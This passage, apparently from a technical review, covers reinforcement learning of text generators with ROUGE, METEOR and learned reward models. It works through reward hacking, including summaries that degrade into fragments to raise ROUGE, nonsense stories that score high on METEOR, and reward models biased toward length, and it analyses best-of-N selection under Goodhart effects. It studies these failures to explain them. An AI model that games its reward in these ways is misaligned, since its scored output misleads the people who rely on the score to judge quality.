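Their main dataset pairs about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with the bullet-point highlights the sites published alongside them. After trimming, the average article has 632 words and the average reference text has 53. The network could write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. Reference texts in this dataset almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice, so a rule stopped the finished system from repeating one.

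Paulus and colleagues first trained the network with SFT. They then continued training in two separate runs, one using self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the only reward and the other mixing self-critical training with SFT. For 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary without knowing which system had written it. They gave scores from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written the summary was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

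| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| SFT and ROUGE-L reward mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone, without an SFT term, raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points (ROUGE scores are percentages here and below) but cut readability by more than a third. Google's translation test had found no change in human ratings after training on GLEU, but Google had kept an SFT term in the objective throughout.

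The mixed run scored highest on both human ratings, but it beat SFT by only about 0.3 points on each. The paper reports no significance test, so it is safer to conclude only that mixing prevented the damage. On a second dataset, from the New York Times, both kinds of reward training raised ROUGE-1 by about three points over SFT, but nobody rated those summaries.

### Why sentence fragments score well

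One test article reports that the racing driver Jenson Button failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The model trained on the reward alone began its summary with a sentence copied almost word for word from the article. It later produced fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races.", and it finished with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1. The SFT model's summary, written mostly in complete sentences, scored 41.58, and the mixed model's scored 44.00.

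The arithmetic of F1 explains why such fragments pay. If the output has $n$ words, the reference text has $m$, and $M$ of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{m+n}.$$

Adding a word always increases the denominator by 1, and it increases the numerator by 2 if the word matches. If the word has a probability $p$ of matching, the expected score rises whenever

$$p > \frac{M}{m+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

Adding a word to a summary with an F1 of 0.40 raises the score, on average, if the word has more than a 20% chance of matching the reference. Words such as "in" and "and" have a much higher chance than that, because nearly every 50-word reference contains them. Finishing a sentence properly may require several words that are less likely to match.

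The Button summary fits this account. From "Lewis Hamilton has" onwards, the fragments contain 14 words. Five of these match words in the reference text that the summary had not already used up: "Lewis", "Hamilton", "in", "races" (which a stemmer reduces to "race") and "and". That is 36%, against a threshold of about 25%. By a hand count, the fragments lift the summary's ROUGE-1 from about 50 to about 53. (The published figure is lower, probably because the paper splits the text into words differently.)

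The reward was ROUGE-L, which is supposed to take word order into account. But for texts of several sentences, Lin's definition compares each reference sentence with each output sentence and pools the matches. Order then matters only within a sentence, and the next word after a full stop can match anywhere. Paulus and colleagues do not specify which version they used as the reward. If it was this one, splitting the text into short pieces made ROUGE-L close to ROUGE-1. The standard software also ignores punctuation, so the stray full stops would not have lowered the score. Storytelling models trained on METEOR, another overlap score, also produced strings of common words.

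When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence, even though isolated words can't form matching pairs. The same inequality may explain this, if the reward was also an F1 score. ROUGE-2 scores on this dataset are around 0.16, so adding a word raises the expected score if it has more than about an 8% chance of completing a matching pair. Continuing to copy from the article could well meet that threshold until the summary reaches the length limit.

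The Button summary was also factually wrong. It said that Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg in a race that Button never started. In the article, Lewis Hamilton had beaten Rosberg, but the matching words earn the same credit whichever driver they describe. The other two models also made factual errors. The SFT model put Button in Azerbaijan, and the mixed model named the wrong driver as Button's team-mate. In this example at least, mixing in the SFT loss restored the grammar, but the summary was still inaccurate.

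### The mixed loss and its weight

The mixed run minimizes

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984,$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the self-critical loss. The SFT loss acts as a grammar lesson. It raises the probability of the complete sentences in the reference texts, which leaves less probability for "And." as a sentence of its own.

With $\gamma$ set to 0.9984, the self-critical reward loss gets 624 times as much weight as the SFT loss, but this doesn't show how much each loss affected training, because the losses differ in size. Paulus and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a scaling factor that allows for this difference. The SFT loss uses the log-probability of the reference text unscaled, while the reward loss multiplies the log-probability of the sampled text by the difference between the ROUGE scores of the sample and the greedy output.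 If the sample scores 0.03 higher, the effective ratio is about 19 to 1. Over many samples, the differences are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so much of their effect cancels out, while the SFT loss always pushes towards the reference texts. The paper gives no results for other weights.

### A second set of human ratings

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on the same news data with a stronger starting model. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles.

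| Text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| After training on ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| After training on ROUGE-L and question answering | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human reference text | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

ROUGE-1 rose by 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 in the 2017 experiment, and readability fell even further. The summaries typically began well and then turned into meaningless text. ROUGE-2, which the reward did not include, fell by 1.5 points. One would expect matching word pairs to fall while matching words rise if the text is breaking into fragments. But ROUGE-2 doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because it rose in the run that Paulus and colleagues' raters found least readable.

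The third row of the table adds a reward based on question answering. A program masks names in the article's sentences to turn them into questions, and a question-answering system tries to answer them from the summary alone. The reward rises with the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones, and with the probability the system gives to the correct answer. Scialom and colleagues combined these two scores with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to the human ratings from the 2017 experiment. The resulting model gained relevance with almost no loss of readability. With equal weights, which gave ROUGE-L more influence, readability dropped to 5.94.

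All of these runs used a mixed loss, so mixing in SFT did not prevent the collapse in the ROUGE run. It is hard to say why mixing worked in 2017 but not here, partly because the paper doesn't make clear what weight its ROUGE run used. $\gamma$ multiplies the reward loss, so the earlier value of 0.9984 gave the SFT loss very little weight. Scialom and colleagues misread that value as a sign that a ROUGE reward needs a lot of support from the SFT loss, and they present their own value of 0.5 for the question-answering rewards as evidence that a better reward needs less. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9984 to 0.5 in fact makes the SFT loss 624 times heavier relative to the reward loss, so the readable summaries may be due as much to SFT as to the new reward.

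Scialom and colleagues also measured how well ROUGE predicts human ratings. Across the summaries that raters had scored in 2017, its rank correlation with ratings of readability and relevance was only 0.12 to 0.18. One of the three systems that wrote those summaries had been trained on ROUGE-L alone. Its summaries had high ROUGE scores but low ratings, which probably lowered the correlation. ROUGE may well predict quality better among summaries that weren't optimized for it.

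By 2021, summarizers started from large networks already trained on vast amounts of general text. *RewardsOfSum* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2021) added ROUGE-L rewards to the training of one such network, PEGASUS, on nine datasets. The gains were mostly small. With all the training data, the best ROUGE-1 rose from 40.58 to 40.88 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 52.98 to 54.30 on summaries of US legislation. The paper includes no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice the difference.

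Parnell and colleagues varied the weight of the SFT loss to choose the mixture. (In their formula $\gamma$ multiplies that loss, the reverse of the earlier convention.) On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 was 35.56 with an SFT weight of 0.9, 24.36 with 0.5, and 3.50 with 0.1.

The 2017 reward-trained model behind the Button summary scored well but read badly, whereas here training reduced ROUGE-1, the score it was meant to raise, to 3.50. This may have happened because the model chose each word with the correct preceding words already in place, as in SFT, so the reward applied to texts that the model would not have written by itself. The damage also took time to build up, as an SFT weight of 0.1 still gave a ROUGE-1 of 40.30 in a run limited to 1,000 articles and 2,000 updates. An SFT weight of 0.0016 had been enough for Paulus and colleagues, so the weight that works in one system is a poor guide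 to what another needs.

### Radiology reports

After examining a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes out the findings and then a short summary. Word overlap seems a dangerous reward for generating the summary, because one word can reverse a diagnosis. In an example from *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019), the radiologist reports a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A summary that wrongly reports no pneumothorax scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while one that correctly reports it in different words scores 0.44.

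They therefore added a second, factual reward. A rule-based program records which conditions from a list, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, are reported as present in a summary. The reward is the share of conditions on which the generated summary and the reference text agree. In the combined loss, the ROUGE-L and factual rewards each had a weight of 0.97, and the SFT loss had a weight of 0.03.

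The table gives results for about 19,000 test reports from Stanford's hospital. Factual F1 measures how accurately the summaries report each condition, averaged across conditions, so a model that never mentions rare conditions can't score well. All three reward runs started from the SFT model and kept the SFT loss.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 |
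| Factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 |

The ROUGE reward alone raised factual F1 by 7.3 points, compared with 10.0 for a reward designed to improve factual correctness. At a second hospital, in Rhode Island, the gains were 4.0 and 6.1 points. This is some of the best evidence in favour of an overlap reward, because the ROUGE-only loss did not include factual F1.

Part of the explanation is that the SFT model overused the stock phrase "no significant interval change", which means that nothing important has changed since the last X-ray. The phrase appeared in 34% of the model's summaries but only 17% of the radiologists'. When the reference text lists specific findings, the phrase shares almost no words with it, so an overlap reward favours outputs that name the findings. After training on both rewards, the phrase appeared in 24% of the model's summaries. Radiologists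 also describe the same condition in much the same words from one report to the next, which makes shared words a better guide to shared content than they are in news.

Two radiologists compared the SFT model's summaries of 50 reports with those of the model trained on both rewards. They preferred the reward-trained model overall in 48% of comparisons and the SFT model in 28%. They judged the reward-trained model more factually correct in 31% and less so in 14%, with ties in the rest. But they found it more fluent in only 7% and less fluent in 33%. One of its summaries ends by listing "aspiration or aspiration" among the possible causes. The loss of fluency was much smaller than in news summarization. The radiologists did not see summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone, so we can't tell from their preferences how much of the improvement came from the overlap reward.

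### Summaries made of whole sentences

An *extractive* summarizer selects sentences from the article and copies them, so it can't produce a fragment unless the article already contains one. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a system, REFRESH, on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. It picks three sentences from a CNN article or four from a Daily Mail article, and its reward is the average of the F1 scores for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

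SFT is awkward for this task because the reference highlights don't show which sentences to extract, so developers have to infer the labels. If they label every sentence that resembles the highlights, they get too many; in one article, 12 of 31 sentences qualified. If they label only the set of sentences with the highest ROUGE, they leave out other sets that are nearly as good. In the same article, the best set scored 59.3 and the next three scored between 57.1 and 57.5, so a ROUGE reward gives all four similar credit.

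The number of possible extracts is still too large for a randomly initialized policy to explore. Before training, REFRESH takes the ten sentences with the highest individual ROUGE scores, tries their combinations, and keeps the best 5 (for CNN) or 15 (for the Daily Mail). During training it samples only from this list, not from the policy, so the update amounts to SFT on several good extracts, each weighted by its ROUGE score. This makes training stable, and it also prevents the policy from searching for unusual ways to earn the reward.

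REFRESH had a ROUGE-1 of 40.0 on the combined test set, compared with 39.6 for copying the first few sentences of each article and 35.5 for an earlier extractive network trained on inferred labels. Five people then ranked four summaries for each of 20 articles: REFRESH's extract, the opening sentences, a summary from a leading system that writes its own text, and the human highlights. They ranked REFRESH first 35% of the time and the human highlights first 39% of the time, and the difference between the two in rankings was not statistically significant.

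In a second test, people answered 71 questions about the same articles after reading only a summary. They answered 66% correctly from REFRESH's extracts, 36% from the opening sentences and 29% from the other system's summaries.

Those differences are far larger than a gap of 0.4 in ROUGE-1 would suggest. However, Narayan and colleagues wrote the questions from the human highlights, so the test favours any system that recovers the content of those highlights, which a ROUGE reward encourages. Participants also never saw extracts from the same network trained without the reward. Their ratings show that a ROUGE-trained system can produce summaries that people like, but not how much the ROUGE reward contributed.

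Some systems combine extraction and abstraction. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) uses one network to select sentences and another to compress and paraphrase them. A policy gradient trains the selection step, so the reinforcement learning operates on whole sentences even though the final text is new.

### Selecting an answer from a passage

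Question-answering systems of the same period had even less freedom. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a system receives a question and a Wikipedia passage, then marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Researchers report exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which measures word overlap as ROUGE-1 does.

*DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) used F1 as a reward because the usual SFT loss compares positions in the passage and ignores the words there. In the paper's example, the question asks which team some people consider one of the greatest in NBA history, and the reference answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". Under the SFT loss, "Warriors" is no better than "history", because both start and end in the wrong places. With F1 as the reward, "Warriors" scores 0.25, "Golden State Warriors" scores 0.6 and "history"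 scores 0.

The training was self-critical, and the SFT loss ran alongside it from the beginning instead of coming first. The network learned the weights of the two losses together with everything else:

$$L = \frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2} L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_2^2} L_{\text{RL}} + \log \sigma_1^2 + \log \sigma_2^2.$$

Raising $\sigma_2$ reduces the influence of the reward loss, and the logarithm stops the network from raising it without limit. Without the SFT loss, the policy hardly learned. Combining the two losses gave a modest benefit. Removing the reward lowered exact match from 74.5% to 73.8% and F1 from 83.1% to 82.1%. A change to the network's architecture contributed more.

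Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, found a weakness in the self-critical version. For example, the correct answer might be "Denver Broncos", which the greedy output matches, while the sampled answer is "champion Denver Broncos". The sample has an F1 of 0.8 and the baseline is 1, so the sample gets a weight of −0.2. Training then makes "Broncos" less likely as the end of the answer, although it is the correct end. They instead compare the two answers and always reinforce the better one. With this change, the reward raised exact match by 0.7 points and F1 by 0.9, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for ordinary self-critical training.

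These systems made mild mistakes. When asked which high-maintenance part Tesla's motor did not need, the self-critical model answered "constantly servicing and replacing mechanical brushes", while the reference answer was "mechanical brushes". The model's answer is too long, but it is readable and contains the right words. Its F1 is only 0.5, so the reward discourages the error.

Several features of the task make the reward hard to exploit. A passage of 120 words contains 7,260 possible answers, far fewer than the number of texts a summarizer could write. Each answer is an unbroken stretch of human writing, so a policy can't collect "in" and "and" from different places. Because reference answers are usually just a few words long, irrelevant words quickly lower precision.

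A short answer can share most of its words with the reference and still be wrong. For example, "guilty" has an F1 of 0.67 against "not guilty". One way to reduce the relative value of near misses is to give a bonus for an exact match. *Joint Training of Candidate Extraction and Answer Selection for Reading Comprehension* (2018) uses a reward of 2 for an exact match, the F1 score for a partial match and −1 for an answer with no words in common, so the reward for an exact match is more than twice that for any partial match.

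### Writing questions

Question generation reverses the task and lacks these protections. The system receives a passage and an answer, and must write a question that the answer correctly answers. Such systems could help tutor students or create training data. SQuAD contains only one reference question for each answer, although many others would be valid, so researchers looked for rewards that did not depend on matching it.

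*Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (Hosking and Riedel, 2019) tested several rewards for training question generators. One uses a question-answering system that reads the passage and tries to answer the generated question. The reward is the F1 score between its answer and the intended one, so it still measures word overlap, but in the answer rather than in the question the policy writes. Another reward uses a language model, a network that estimates how probable a piece of text is, and is higher for more probable questions. A third uses a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated questions from human-written ones.

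Training on the question-answering reward alone raised that system's F1 by 3.9 points, but it also produced questions such as "who in anglicans ?" The passage names John and Charles Wesley as founders of the United Methodist Church and puts the word "anglicans" in brackets right after their names. The question is barely English, but "anglicans" directs the answering system to the names beside it. On the same passage, the model trained on the language-model reward repeated the phrase "according to the writings of the church's founders" over and over, because the language model gave the repetition a high probability.

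Combining the two rewards avoided the worst of this problem and improved both scores. Three human judges rated 300 questions from 1 to 5, and their ratings conflicted with those scores.

| Questions from | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Model trained on both rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Model trained on both rewards and the discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| People (reference questions) | 4.67 | 4.72 |

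BLEU against the reference questions, which was not used as a reward, fell in every run, by between 1.8 and 4.5 points from a starting level of 13.5. For the models that people rated, the human scores also fell, while the scores used for training rose. An overlap score can therefore be a useful check on a model that was not trained on it, even if it would make a poor reward.

At least one reward for question writing avoided this failure. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) found that a reward for relevance reduced a major type of error in earlier systems, questions that refer to something not in the source document.

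The scores that Hosking and Riedel used as rewards correlated somewhat with human ratings. The correlation was 0.44 between the question-answering score and relevance, and 0.36 between the language-model score and fluency. Most of that agreement came from low scores, which usually indicated a poor question, while high scores did not reliably indicate a good one. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggest generating many questions with an SFT model and using the scores to rank or filter them, which would influence the questions people see without training the model to exploit the scores.

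## Rewards learned from people in place of overlap, 2018 to 2020

When ROUGE rewards made summaries unreadable, researchers first tried to fix the problem by mixing in supervised fine-tuning or adding a second reward formula. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups replaced the formula with a neural network trained to score outputs. They trained the network on human-written stories, human ratings or human comparisons, then used its scores as rewards to train a text generator.

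### High-scoring nonsense in storytelling

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, worked on visual storytelling, in which a system writes a short story about five photos from an album, usually one sentence per photo. Many different stories can fit the same photos. Given pictures of two children on a porch, one person wrote about the first day of school and another about siblings making up after a quarrel. The dataset has five human stories for each set of photos.

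They trained a story generator on each of four overlap scores: BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr. METEOR matches single words, allows for synonyms and shared roots, and gives recall more weight than precision. CIDEr gives credit for n-grams that an output shares with most of the references, and counts rare n-grams more heavily. In the table, BLEU-1 uses single words only, and BLEU-4 is the usual BLEU.

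| Training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR reward | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU reward | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr reward | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |
| Learned reward | 63.8 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 |

The METEOR-trained model reached a METEOR score of 40.2 with text such as "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." The ROUGE-trained model repeated "we the was a . and to the ." ROUGE-trained summarizers had produced similar fragments, but usually after a readable opening. Checking a second score would have exposed the problem, since METEOR training halved BLEU-4 and ROUGE training reduced it to zero.

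BLEU and CIDEr had the opposite weakness, giving many sensible stories scores close to zero. One story that fitted the photos began "I had a great time at the restaurant today. The food was delicious." Its BLEU-3 was zero because the reference praised the chicken, the greens and the fruit in quite different words. If a sampled story and its baseline both score zero, the update is zero. That would explain why training on these two scores hardly changed the model, and why training on CIDEr did not even raise CIDEr.

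### Learning a reward from human stories

Wang and colleagues turned to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from examples of good behavior to a reward that would explain them. Here the examples are the human stories. The reward is a neural network $R_\theta$ that reads a sentence together with its photo and outputs a number. It never compares the sentence with a reference text. The method is adversarial, because the reward network and the policy train against each other:

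1. Start with an SFT story generator as the policy $\pi$, and let it write stories for sets of photos.
2. Train the reward network to score human stories above the policy's stories, by maximizing
$$\mathbb{E}_{W \sim \text{people}}\big[R_\theta(W)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{W \sim \pi}\big[R_\theta(W)\big].$$
3. Hold the reward network fixed and train the policy by policy gradient to maximize
$$\mathbb{E}_{W \sim \pi}\big[R_\theta(W) - \log \pi(W)\big].$$
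4. Switch between steps 2 and 3 every 50 or 100 iterations.

The term $-\log \pi(W)$ rewards the policy for writing stories to which it assigns low probability, which keeps it from always writing the same high-scoring story. The optimal policy under this objective writes each story with probability proportional to $e^{R_\theta(W)}$, so a story that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

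A policy can exploit a fixed formula such as METEOR throughout training. The adversarial method keeps retraining its reward network, so if the policy started writing "a of the", those strings would become negative examples in the next round and their scores should fall. This doesn't guarantee better text, and Hosking and Riedel's similar discriminator had not made generated questions more fluent.

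The learned reward worked well for stories. Crowdworkers saw a human story beside a generated one and had to pick the human one, with five workers judging each of 150 stories. They mistook the generated story for the human one 38% of the time for the learned-reward model, 22% for the SFT model, 23% for the BLEU-trained model and 14% for the CIDEr-trained model. In direct comparisons with the SFT stories, workers found the learned-reward stories more relevant to the photos by 62% to 25% and more expressive by 66% to 19%. The overlap scores in the table show little of this improvement.

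An ordinary generative adversarial network, which uses a similar contest but a different loss, fooled the workers 34% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training a reward against human stories, and less from the details of this version.

### Learning a reward from ratings

A reward network trained in this way learns what human writing looks like, but not which texts people prefer. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used ratings instead. Its data covered 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each with one human summary (the highlights) and four system summaries. Five crowdworkers had rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1.

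Böhm and colleagues first measured how well existing scores agreed with these ratings. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article. The last column shows, for each score, what share of the summaries it marked as good met this definition.

| Score | Rank correlation with ratings | Correct when it identified a summary as good |
|---|---|---|
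| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39% |
| BLEU | 0.311 | 41% |
| Cosine of BERT embeddings | 0.312 | 44% |
| Learned reward | 0.505 | 56% |

At most two in five summaries can count as good, so random picks could be right up to 40% of the time. ROUGE may have done little better than that. Embedding cosine similarity was slightly better at finding good summaries, but its correlation was no higher than BLEU's.

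The learned reward in the last row is a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgments to score outputs. It reads the article and the summary, without a reference text. BERT turns each into a vector, and a small network on top computes a reward $r$ from the two. Training uses pairs of summaries of the same article. The model's probability that people prefer summary $i$ to summary $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}},$$

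and training raises this probability whenever people did rate $i$ higher. A lead of one point in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Training the network to predict the ratings themselves worked slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.487.

Böhm and colleagues also distinguish a good reward from a good evaluation metric. A metric should rank summaries correctly at every level of quality, while a reward mostly needs to separate the best from the rest, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest. ROUGE-2 failed to separate them, since summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 as summaries with lower ratings.

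To test the new reward, they retrained Chen and Bansal's select-and-rewrite summarizer. One version kept the original ROUGE reward and the other used the learned reward, with an added rule that kept its summaries to about the same length. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised the average rating from 1.75 to 2.20. Its summary got the higher rating for 75% of the articles, against 15% for the ROUGE version. Part of the reason was that six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward version's.

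The first test used only 20 articles, though the difference in ratings was statistically significant. In a second test, on 30 articles, an extractive summarizer trained with the learned reward averaged a rating of 2.52, while the ROUGE-trained REFRESH averaged 2.27. Those two systems differ in much more than their rewards, so the first comparison is more informative.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

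Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea at OpenAI with far more data and much larger models. They used Reddit posts whose writers had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) avoided CNN and Daily Mail articles partly because the reference texts there are poor. On a scale from 1 to 7, its labelers gave the human-written highlights an average of 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the opening sentences scored much higher. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the website's editors assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. A model rewarded for resembling such highlights learns to make the same omissions and unsupported additions.

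Labelers chose the better of two summaries of the same post in about 65,000 comparisons. A reward model, which began as a copy of the SFT summarizer, then learned to predict their choices with the same pairwise loss that Böhm and colleagues used. Finally, PPO trained the summarizer to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

The researchers put much of their effort into the labels. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered mediocre. This time, the researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments. In one test, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

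Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human reference texts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%. Labelers liked longer summaries and the models had learned to write them, so correcting for length reduced this to 65%. Stiennon and colleagues found that these models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT models, although people liked their summaries more.

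Some of this advantage may reflect the labelers' tastes. In *On learning to summarize* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist objects that the people who judged the final models seem to be the same ones who supplied the training comparisons, so it is unsurprising that they liked the result. The study also lacks a model trained by SFT on new, high-quality summaries that took as much labeler time as the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a baseline was too expensive. Outside OpenAI, however, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the procedure with openly available models and again found large improvements that grew with model size.

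### Best-of-N selection as a test of ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE as a target. Training one policy on ROUGE and another on the reward model would have been the obvious way, but the outcome would depend on learning rates, KL penalties and other settings that might suit one reward better than the other. They used *best-of-N selection* instead:

1. Draw $N$ summaries of a post from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model.
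2. Score all of them with the metric.
3. Keep the one with the highest score.
4. Ask labelers whether they prefer it to the human reference text.

With $N = 1$ this is the SFT model, and a larger $N$ optimizes the metric more strongly. No weights change, so training instability can't cause the result. Only the order of the scores matters, so the metric's scale has no effect. Stiennon and colleagues ran the test on ROUGE and three reward models, with up to 2,048 summaries per post.

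Choosing the summary with the highest ROUGE score from $N$ candidates improved quality at first. But quality peaked at a smaller $N$ than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level, then fell much faster as $N$ grew further.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The reward models were trained on labelers' comparisons, which probably raised their peaks. ROUGE had the advantage of using the reference text for every post, while the reward models had only the post. But a copy of the reference text, which gets a perfect ROUGE score, would win only half of its comparisons with the original, because labelers have no reason to prefer either one. None of these differences explains why quality fell after the peak.

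By the standards of reinforcement learning, this was mild optimization. The KL divergence between the selected summaries and the SFT model's ordinary output is

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 3.2 nats for $N = 64$ and 6.6 nats for $N = 2{,}048$ (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). The two main PPO policies were 14 and 18 nats from their SFT models. To move 10 nats by selection would take around 60,000 samples, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. These distances are not directly comparable, because PPO uses up more divergence for the same gain in reward. At equal reward, though, labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, which suggests that the selection test says something about training as well.

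### Why a decent correlation is not enough

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model, ROUGE agreed with labelers' preferences about 58% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 69% of the time. ROUGE did better than random guessing, which would agree 50% of the time, but no better than a simple measure of how much a summary copied from the post, which also agreed with labelers 58% of the time.

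That figure describes typical pairs of summaries. Best-of-N selection depends on the few with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make the difference exact. Let $u$ be an output's position in the metric's ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at that position. The expected quality of the selected output is

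$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's position. For $N = 1$ it is flat, and every output counts equally. For $N = 64$, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1% of the ranking, and for $N = 2{,}048$, half come from the top 0.034%. A random sample of 2,500 rated outputs, the size of Böhm and colleagues' dataset, would contain on average fewer than one output from that top 0.034%, so a correlation with human ratings measured on the sample gives almost no information about outputs in that range.

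Suppose, for illustration, that a metric ranks outputs perfectly except that the top 1% are nonsense. Quality equals the position $u$ up to 0.99 and is zero above that. The correlation between the metric's ranking and true quality is 0.94, better than any real metric achieves. Selection nevertheless gives these results:

| Samples ($N$) | Average quality of the selected output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
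| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.08 |

With 64 samples, selection is hardly better than taking a single output at random, and with 256 it is far worse.

But a weak correlation can be harmless. Gui and colleagues prove that if a metric equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed errors, choosing the highest-scoring output never lowers quality on average, however large the errors are. If extreme errors are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, the highest scores eventually come from errors alone, and quality falls back to that of a random output. If the errors vary most among bad outputs, the chosen outputs can be worse than random ones.

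Overlap scores may well have errors of this last kind. A coherent story rarely matches a reference word for word, so its METEOR score stays moderate, while nonsense can get almost any score, including one higher than a coherent story's. An SFT model seldom writes such extreme nonsense, but milder versions may be enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper, points out that a score can already have large errors close to a model's ordinary output, and that selection can exploit them without changing the model.

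Correlation is still useful in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 outputs per prompt. In six of them, all on a programming benchmark, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average output. One reward model did best when choosing between only two samples, and correctness had fallen by six percentage points at 32. Even so, ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure taken from the top of the ranking at predicting where limiting $N$ would help. A metric that ranks ordinary outputs well is less likely to fail under selection, though it may.

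A metric's agreement with people can also change as the generator improves. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labelers 50% of the time, no better than chance. The larger reward model still agreed with them 62% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with one another on those pairs. Once all the summaries are fairly good, word overlap no longer helps identify the better one.

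### Learned rewards fail later

The larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the shorter version higher only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The smaller model usually gave a reference summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice.

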